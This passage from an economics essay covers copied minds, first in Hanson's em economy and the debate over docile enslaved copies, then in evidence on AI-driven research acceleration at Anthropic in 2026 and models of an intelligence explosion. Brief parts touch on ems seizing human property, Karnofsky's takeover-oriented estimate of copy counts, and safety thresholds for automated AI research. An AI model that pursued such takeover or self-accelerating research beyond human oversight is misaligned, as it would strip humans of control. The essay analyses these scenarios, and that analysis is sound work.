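The argument depends on the second clan being nearly as good as the first. If Jane could do only half as much work, employers would pay up to $20,000 for a John. If no other clan could do the job at all, John's clan could ask for most of what the work was worth. This might be normal for an exceptional scientist, whose copies can solve problems that nobody else's can. But her clan could keep its price high only while it acted together. If each copy set her own price, the copies would undercut each other just as John's and Jane's clans do.

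A thousand originals would preserve far more variety than one, and Hanson expects employers to want teams that combine different information and ways of thinking. But the thousand clans would have to cover the entire economy, so a specialised field of science might be left with copies of only three or four people. If those people shared a mistake, nobody else would be there to notice it.

### Would owners prefer docile workers?

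Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong about who would be copied. In his first review, he suggests that if human owners choose which brains to copy, they would choose the most "robot-like" people, such as humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint.

Caplan's (2016) argument has five steps. Most people won't regard ems as human, so the law won't either. Humans will decide at the beginning whom to copy and what conditions the copies live in. Owners usually have a selfish reason to treat workers well, because they don't know how much each worker can do. Copying removes that reason, because an owner could make a few dozen copies, promise them life or death depending on their results, and then demand the same performance from every later copy. Finally, owners will have selected ems too docile to rebel, so nothing will change as the em economy grows. Caplan doesn't find this horrifying,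 because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

Docile slaves are also cheaper, he adds in another 2016 post on Econlib, since owners don't need to spend money on frightening them.

Hanson's main answer is that docile workers aren't the most productive ones. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he writes that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly motivate people in other ways. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by torture. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he asks Caplan to name any highly productive workers who are robot-like, and says he found no mention of such workers in the dozens of articles he read on productivity.

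Caplan replied on Econlib that this research is about workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit. They worked extremely hard for fear of execution and soon produced a bomb. He argues that slave owners used rewards as well as terror because they couldn't tell what each slave was capable of. An owner who killed every slave below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine-tenths of them. Copies of one person all have the same ability, so an owner could set a demanding target that they could all meet.

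The Soviet bomb is only one example, and it somewhat favours Caplan because the scientists knew from the American bomb that one was possible and had help from spies. Targets are also much easier to set for accounting than for discovery. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, three dozen copies doing their best will all fail about 70 percent of the time. If the owner punishes them anyway, the survivors have a good reason to choose safer problems.

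Selecting for docility also means accepting less ability. If one in a hundred of a million volunteers were docile, and ability followed a bell curve and was unrelated to docility, the best docile volunteer would on average be about one standard deviation less able than the best volunteer overall. That is a small difference between two people near the top, but small differences decide who gets the work when anyone can hire the best. Docile copies would win jobs only where their obedience was worth more to employers than the lost ability.

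Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, considers which kinds of work slavery suited in the past. Owners used full control and frequent pain mainly for work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton. For complex jobs, they often let slaves make their own decisions and keep some income. He notes that slaves were usually a minority, and puts them at about 10 percent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. His figure for the South is much too low, since slaves were about a third of its population in 1860. He concludes that some em jobs might suit slavery, but most would be too complex.

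Hanson also argues that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. In the accounting example, the owner of an enslaved John could keep his $526, but would lose money if slavery made John 6 percent less productive. This argument is weaker under Hanson's looser estimate of wages. If an em's work was worth four times his running costs, an owner would profit even from a slave who did a third as much as a free em.

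Owners might also find it hard to supervise ems. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's, pointed out that a human who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them about once every three or four years as the ems experience time. Owners could use other ems as overseers, but those ems would need supervision too.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worried that owners might go further, altering and drugging ems until they could think about nothing except their current task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that this would make them worse workers, because breaks improve productivity and a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities outside the task. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is exactly the kind of person employers in an em economy would want to copy unaltered. Hanson's argument is persuasive for research, where the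 next task is often unclear, but less so for a copy that exists for only an hour to check invoices.

The disagreement affects much of Hanson's book. Caplan checked 23 statements from a few randomly chosen pages and judged the book about 80 percent wrong. Hanson set four statements aside and counted 12 disagreements in the other 19. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. If Caplan is right, an em economy might have an enormous amount of careful routine work and very few of the creative people whom Haldane and Karnofsky wanted to copy.

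### A world of genetic clones

In his notes *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the writer Gwern Branwen imagines clans in a world where people reproduce mainly by genetic cloning. Each clone starts as a baby, so these clans can't take over an occupation in a few months as Hanson's could. Over many lifetimes, they drift toward the work that suits them, because a clan that has produced good pilots for a century can recruit and train the next ones cheaply.

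Clans would gain mostly from what they learned about themselves. Their schools could teach thousands of nearly identical children and improve the lessons each year. A clan prone to an illness could watch for it in each member from birth. Clones also differ less from one another than other people do, so Gwern estimates that a clan could run 10 to 100 times as many equally good experiments with the same number of people.

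The results might not help anyone outside the clan. In Gwern's scenario, scientists can cure cancer in copies of one man, Mike, much as scientists in our world can cure it in mice. A clan would also have little reason to test whether its discoveries worked for others, since that would help its competitors. Gwern thinks clan secrets would seriously slow science. Such secrecy would undo much of the benefit of copying a researcher, which depends on many people being able to use her ideas.

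Gwern also tries to estimate whether clones would make the world less diverse, using a simulated trait that depends half on genes. The trait's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.77, but this seems to come from a mistake in the code, which adds too little variation for upbringing and chance (0.29 where the usual formula gives 0.71). With the usual formula, diversity would fall only if some clans outgrew others. That would probably happen, and he expects selection to favour people at the extremes.

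One of his ideas makes the case for cloning geniuses somewhat stronger. Some traits may depend on an exact combination of many genes, so that losing even one removes the effect. Behavioural geneticists call this emergenesis, and it might explain why the children of outstanding people are often able but rarely outstanding. A clone would keep the whole combination. Nobody has shown that genius works this way, and the clone would still need the right teachers and problems.

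Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families. Gwern expects clones to be loyal too, but to disagree about politics, because political views depend less on genes than many other traits do. Unlike a clone, a state copy would start with the original's politics.

### Which questions would the geniuses answer?

Hanson and Gwern mostly discuss which workers would win a job. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask which jobs a manager should give to geniuses, and what happens to everyone else when AI makes genius plentiful.

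Their idea of a genius comes from a story about John von Neumann. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The easy way to find how far the fly travels is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so it flies 15 miles. Von Neumann answered immediately and said he had added up the infinite series of trips. He could work out the answer from the beginning, so he didn't need the trick.

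In the model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and people know the answer to only one, in the middle. Nearby questions have similar answers. A routine worker applies the known answer to other questions, which becomes less reliable with distance. If *d* is the distance from the known answer, her work is worth

1 − d/q

until *d* reaches *q*, after which guessing is worse than doing nothing. A genius finds the exact answer to any question, but the effort costs more the further it is from what people know, so his work is worth

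1 − ηd²

where η (eta) measures how costly new answers are. The table uses *q* = 0.3 and η = 2.

| Distance from the known answer | Value of a routine worker | Value of a genius | Genius's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Geniuses add the most on questions at a distance of 0.3 from the known answer, exactly where routine workers stop being useful. They add less on the hardest questions because those take so much effort. If there are enough geniuses for a fifth of all questions, the manager should assign them the questions at distances between about 0.26 and 0.36. Routine workers answer the closer ones, and nobody answers the more distant ones.

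Now suppose AI geniuses become available in unlimited numbers, but finding new answers is more costly for them than for human geniuses, with η = 3. Agrawal and colleagues assume that in the short run the manager does not reassign the routine workers' questions. A human genius's advantage over an AI one is *d*², so it grows with distance, from 0.09 at 0.3 to 0.25 at 0.5. The human geniuses therefore move to the furthest questions, beyond 0.4, and AI answers all the questions between theirs and the routine workers'.

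In the long run, the manager can replace the routine workers too. AI outperforms them at every distance if its η is at most 1/*q*², or about 11.1 here. Routine workers would therefore lose all their work even to an AI whose costs were more than five times a human genius's. If AI's η were 20, they would keep only their hardest questions, those at distances between about 0.17 and 0.3.

State copies of a human genius would have the same η as the original, so she would have no advantage over them anywhere. The routine workers would also lose their jobs for any values in the ranges that Agrawal and colleagues assume, which are *q* below 0.5 and η of at most 4 for human geniuses.

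That result comes partly from what the model leaves out, including the cost of the hardware a copy runs on. If each answer from a copy cost 0.1 more than one from a routine worker, the routine workers would keep the questions within about 0.03 of the known answer, or 6 percent of the total. The geniuses' answers also disappear after use in the model, whereas in real research routine workers can apply a new answer to the questions around it. An influx of geniuses might therefore create a lot of routine work, although the copies could do that work too.

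### What would still be scarce?

Agrawal and colleagues analyze who does which work, but not what anyone earns. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on their paper, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) argues that pay depends on what remains scarce. He draws on research by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs to consider three cases.

In the first case, there are more problems worth solving than computers to solve them. Computing time has a price, and people earn money by saving it, either by solving problems themselves or by helping when the AI fails. In the second, computing is so plentiful that some of it goes unused, and AI can work without people. Anyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems. In the third, computing is plentiful but every problem still needs a person to take responsibility, use judgement or do something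 physical. Everyone has work and all income goes to labour, but expertise earns less than before because the AI supplies so much of it.

Garicano thinks radiology resembles the third case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. By 2017, AI was beating radiologists on some tests, but hospitals still needed a person because of legal liability and the variety of real patients. When Garicano wrote, demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels.

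In the second case, pay can still hold up if people keep finding new problems for AI to work on. Somebody has to turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the data and check the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80 percent of them, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing the task costs $30, entrepreneurs will keep preparing tasks until computing is scarce again and earns the remaining $50. If preparation costs $90, they won't prepare new tasks, and AI will take the existing jobs.

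This is reassuring about today's AI, but less so about copied people. A copy of a good engineer can work on her own and take responsibility for the result, so the third case wouldn't last. She could also prepare tasks cheaply, which would keep wages above zero. But those wages may be much too low for someone who has to buy food. In Hanson's economy, computing is scarce and work is plentiful, yet almost no ordinary human can earn a living.

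### Who would own a copy?

Who gets the $526 each John has to spare depends on who controls the right to copy him. If his clan or his employer controls it, that party can keep the whole $526 billion. If anyone may copy him, competition between firms will push the price of his work down to the cost of running him, and the surplus will go to customers. Hanson thinks some ems might let anyone copy them, but most would fear "mind-theft", which could expose their secrets and lead to slavery or torture. One stolen copy could be the source of millions, and he admits that a single enslaved em could fill every job in a slave economy.

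Ownership of a worker can be partial. Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights, and expects ordinary debt to be enough for most jobs. A copy from the Duplicator might begin life owing the price of making her. If that was $1 million at 5 percent interest, she would owe $50,000 a year in interest alone, so she could choose her job but couldn't easily stop working.

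Early scans would destroy the brain, so Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that either the first people scanned would have agreed to become ems because they expected good treatment, or somebody would have killed them against their will. He suggests that later ems would feel more in control of their lives if they could veto further copies of themselves.

A veto is only useful if an em can refuse freely. Karnofsky, in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog Cold Takes, thinks digital people would be conscious and should have human rights. But whoever controls their virtual surroundings could control everything they experience, and might reset them to prevent unwelcome changes. The owner of a scientist's saved state could therefore ask her to work in a hundred different ways, restarting her after each refusal until she agreed once. Each time, she would think she was hearing the request for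 the first time.

Temporary copies have a similar problem. Hanson expects ems to regard a copy who ends after an hour's work as a part of their own life that they won't remember. The reviewer in Reason thinks ending copies this way could cause enormous conflict, because each one would be fully aware. Whether Hanson is right depends on how the scientist feels after an hour as the copy, and she can't be certain of that when she agrees to be copied.

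Ordinary humans might lose control too. They would own almost everything at first, and Hanson hopes that ems would respect human property because both groups would depend on the same laws and banks. Caplan objects that ems would live so fast that about a hundred generations might pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be about 40 percent. Hanson replies that he is offering a reasonable hope and can't guarantee anything.

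People might also compete to multiply themselves. Suppose that 999 scientists and their copies each make one copy every ten years, while one scientist and her copies each make one every year. After eleven years, she is in the majority. After twenty, there are about a million of her and 4,000 of everyone else combined, even if she isn't the best scientist. If copies have to earn their living, ability matters as well. But each new copy pushes wages down for everybody, so people who would prefer to wait may feel they have to copy themselves before others take the jobs.

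Hanson thinks that elections giving each em one vote would work badly, and suggests giving faster ems more votes. Since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, votes would then go to whoever spent the most on hardware. Governments could limit copying instead, but he thinks this would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that mass-produced minds could benefit greatly from small amounts of resources, so together they might have a very strong claim to most resources. Ignoring that claim could be a moral catastrophe, but accepting it naively could be disastrous for humans. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want people to plan which minds to create.

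## How far do today's AI systems bear the argument out?

AI companies already make copies of AI systems that do research. Since the summer of 2026, figures have been available for how many copies work at once at one company, Anthropic, along with estimates of how much they speed up its research. Many of the figures are Anthropic's own, published in the months before its shares began trading.

### One training run, many instances

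A company trains a model once, and the chips that did the training can then run instances of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies a company can run as

A × K / c

where *K* is the computing power it has for running models and *c* is what one copy needed at the start. *A* is the quality of the software, so doubling *A* halves what each copy needs. The company can therefore get more copies by buying chips or by improving the software.

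Training an AI takes so much more computing than running one instance that the number of copies could be enormous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if training took 10^30 operations and each copy used 10^14 operations a second, the same amount of computing would run about 300 million copies for a year. Amodei uses the same kind of reasoning to arrive at millions of fast instances, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

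The number of AIs doing research today is much smaller. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's own count of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. An agent is an instance that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code and running it. Even if every agent were as good as an average human researcher, together they would add only 0.3 percent to the world's ten million or so researchers.

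The count leaves out Anthropic's other platforms and all the instances that serve its customers. Customers and researchers compete for chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Anthropic could presumably run many more research agents if it stopped selling access to its models, but the sales help pay for the chips.

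### Can an instance replace an exceptional researcher?

Anthropic also publishes its own estimate of how much of its AI research is done by Claude, its family of models. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

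In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. To reach AL5, Claude would have to, without human help, notice a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's staff made the estimate by dividing the research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had taken it over. They published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks make up the 26 percent. If most of them are programming and data processing, Claude may have taken over a quarter of the work but hardly any of the part that an exceptional researcher is valued for.

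In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the authors may have been especially strict about work on their own questions. Using more agents wouldn't necessarily have helped, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

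Models are better at research that somebody else has already planned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that their scores on a test of reproducing published results from the original code and data rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This work is useful to a laboratory, but a competent student could also do it.

Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving too. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's research, the company compared the next step that a model proposed in a research session with the one that a person chose. The best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This is again a company testing its own product. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing the problem, because a person has already decided that the session is worth having.

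The most impressive claims come from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, and other mathematicians had not verified the collection when it appeared. Even a correct theorem may not be useful, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of their value.

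The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196*, in late November, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He added that Anthropic had since cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A remark in a newsletter isn't enough to establish such a result. But if the proof is sound, an AI model has helped do what the best mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years, so it would be hard to argue that instances of a model can only replace ordinary researchers.

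Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can pick out the one correct proof among thousands of attempts. Proposals for new research programmes, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents had trouble with, are harder to judge.

Amodei thinks AI still can't create the next generation of models without people, though he says it might soon. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post about his November 30 essay, treats such warnings as a familiar sales pitch. Some suspicion is reasonable, but a company that wanted to impress its investors could also have claimed that AI could already do this.

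### How much faster is the research going?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but warned that the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

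METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI contributed mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that agents working alone would soon matter more.

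These estimates depend a lot on choices about the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on those. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

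Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that an exact account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is sensible, but the removal leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

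Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company told regulators it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

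### Why twelve times the work gives twice the progress

Anthropic's employees describe a much bigger change than the benchmarks show. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded this as very weak evidence because the answers came from quick polls on Slack.

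People may also be doing some things quickly that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. In a separate survey on the use of AI tools (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

But even if the employees were right, we shouldn't expect progress to be 12 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a whole research staff would have to work about 5 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. It puts the figure at about 8 times in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the improvement it was then seeing, which the article interprets as staff working 40 times as fast. The last two columns assume that the pace of progress rises with staff speed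 raised to a constant power.

| Who made the estimate | Staff speed needed to double the pace | Implied power | Pace if staff work 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 2.9 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 0.33 | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 0.19 | 1.6 times |

A twelvefold increase in productivity would be consistent with METR's estimate of roughly double the pace, but it wouldn't confirm it, because the employees could be far too optimistic and other things could have sped up the research.

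Anthropic's staff work faster now, but training runs still take weeks and people still have to read what the agents write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic attributes this to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go.

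Older data suggest a larger role for researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled AI progress with a weight of 0.2 on computing power and 0.8 on the number of researchers. Computing power doubled about every two years. With a weight of 0.2, that alone would double output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents grew. With a weight of 0.8 on researchers, 12 times the research labour would make progress about 7 times as fast. But Douglas and Verstyuk took the weights from the share of income that American research organisations paid their staff. AI companies now spend so heavily on chips that the weight on researchers is probably much lower for them.

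*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a similar gap between the number of copies and the speed of progress. In March 2027, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding AI, which together match 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. The company's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would have without AI, because extra coding soon brings diminishing returns and experiments need computing power.

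The forecast's record so far is mixed. Early in 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. After METR's report, thezvi thought research was accelerating several months ahead of the scenario. Both may be right, since the authors graded many predictions about 2025 and he looked at one estimate for October 2026.

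### Copies that improve the next copies

None of this shows that the acceleration would continue by itself. Better tools can double the pace of research once without raising it further, while ideas keep getting harder to find. A software-driven intelligence explosion would need AI's own research to keep speeding up AI progress, even if the company bought no more chips and hired no more people.

Tadepalli models this possibility by separating two kinds of improvement. One is efficiency, which is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 instances. If it finds a way to run each instance on half as many chips, it can run 20,000. Greater efficiency therefore increases the number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones.

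The other is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Once AI can do a task, further improvement on it counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats doing something better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply.

The tasks that only people can do limit how much research effort can grow, however efficient AI becomes. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, even unlimited instances could raise research effort at most about 370-fold at the elasticity of substitution Tadepalli uses, σ = 0.61. Research effort stops rising near that ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

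Improvements in capability can't keep progress from slowing unless efficiency improves too. If AI learns to do more tasks but the chips can't run more instances, the company has to spread the same instances over more work. With a fixed population of AI researchers, progress keeps slowing for the same reason it would with a fixed population of people.

Both improvements therefore have to be fast enough, which Tadepalli expresses as two ratios:

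efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

An intelligence explosion requires both ratios to be above 1. The first measures how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If it is above 1, the research creates more than enough extra instances to carry out the next doubling, so progress accelerates, whereas below 1 it creates too few. We can calculate the ratios from growth rates we observe directly, without knowing λ and β separately.

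Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research effort, measured by staff at the leading companies, at 0.86. At that rate, the number of staff multiplies by about 2.4 each year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so doubling the research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the twofold gain required.

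### Measuring what AI can't yet do

The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He then uses the 96 tasks on which METR measures the horizon to estimate how work is divided between short and long tasks.

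By his estimate, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If such work made up 10 percent of all research, one doubling would leave 4 percent and two would leave 1.6 percent. The horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days, but only 46 percent of that growth comes from better software, and the rest comes from more computing power. With software progress alone, the horizon would double about every nine months.

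At that rate, the human-only share shrinks by almost 70 percent a year, while the condition requires about 28 percent. Tadepalli puts the capability returns at 3.45, well above 1.

He is probably right that this assumption about task length is better than guessing the share of research AI can do. But a task that takes a person ten minutes can still be beyond a model if it depends on judgement that takes years to acquire. METR also mostly uses tasks it can score, so the share of real research that only humans can do may be shrinking more slowly.

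Both ratios are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns. Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

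### How fast is AI getting cheaper to run?

The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency grows. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of this growth differ by a factor of more than ten. The last column below shows each estimate divided by 0.86, the growth rate of research effort.

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
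|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only innovations that help equally at any size | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

The first row is closest to what the model needs, because running costs determine how many instances a company can have. But its estimate comes from a few openly available AI models over a short period. Tadepalli combined all four estimates into his figure of 0.92.

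The measure of research effort could be wrong too. It counts staff, and new staff may be less able than existing ones, as Ekerdt and Wu found for American researchers overall. If the average ability of staff fell by 10 percent a year, the efficiency returns would rise to about 1.2. But the measure also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which the companies greatly increased. If computing made up half of research effort and quadrupled every year (both figures are invented), the efficiency returns would fall to about 0.8. Either correction is large enough to matter when the estimate is 1.07.

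We can also use the efficiency estimates to judge MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, in which AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the computing power that runs AI researchers would have to double every year. That is a thousandfold increase over the decade, which would take an extraordinary amount of construction. If efficiency improves by only 9 percent a year, as in the last row, computing power would have to rise about four million-fold, which seems impossible.

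Other researchers have reached different answers about whether the loop can sustain itself. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the returns to software research between 1 and 4. They assume AI already does all the research, so they don't need a separate condition for capability. Tadepalli cites other central estimates of these returns, ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

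In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues also separate capability from efficiency, but they try to measure the strength of the feedback without first modelling the individual tasks. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's finding two months later doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a company can double its pace with feedback too weak for an explosion, especially while it is still buying chips.

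### Would copies run short of experiments?

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power they need for experiments, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. An instance with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it.

Whitfill and Wu examine how well extra thinking can make up for running fewer experiments. Copies might design each experiment more carefully, or test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If they could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one. But an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and researchers may not find out until they try it on the large one.

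In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion is possible if σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, is above 1 and λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress, however many copies there are. Progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. That seems unlikely, and if it were true, human researchers could produce the explosion without any copies.

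One estimate of σ, 2.58, comes from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to price changes between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose, as we would expect if computing could easily replace labour.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments it could support at close to the size of the newest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments, which suggests that extra staff were a poor replacement. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more researchers are useless without more experiments.

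The two estimates give opposite answers from the same 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Neither is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which is an especially serious problem for the second estimate. But the first estimate ignores the growing size of experiments. If it were correct, allowing for the size of the newest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so reversed it.

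METR had much better data on Anthropic, and saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or any other significant bottleneck, would stop the company's progress over the following twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public report.
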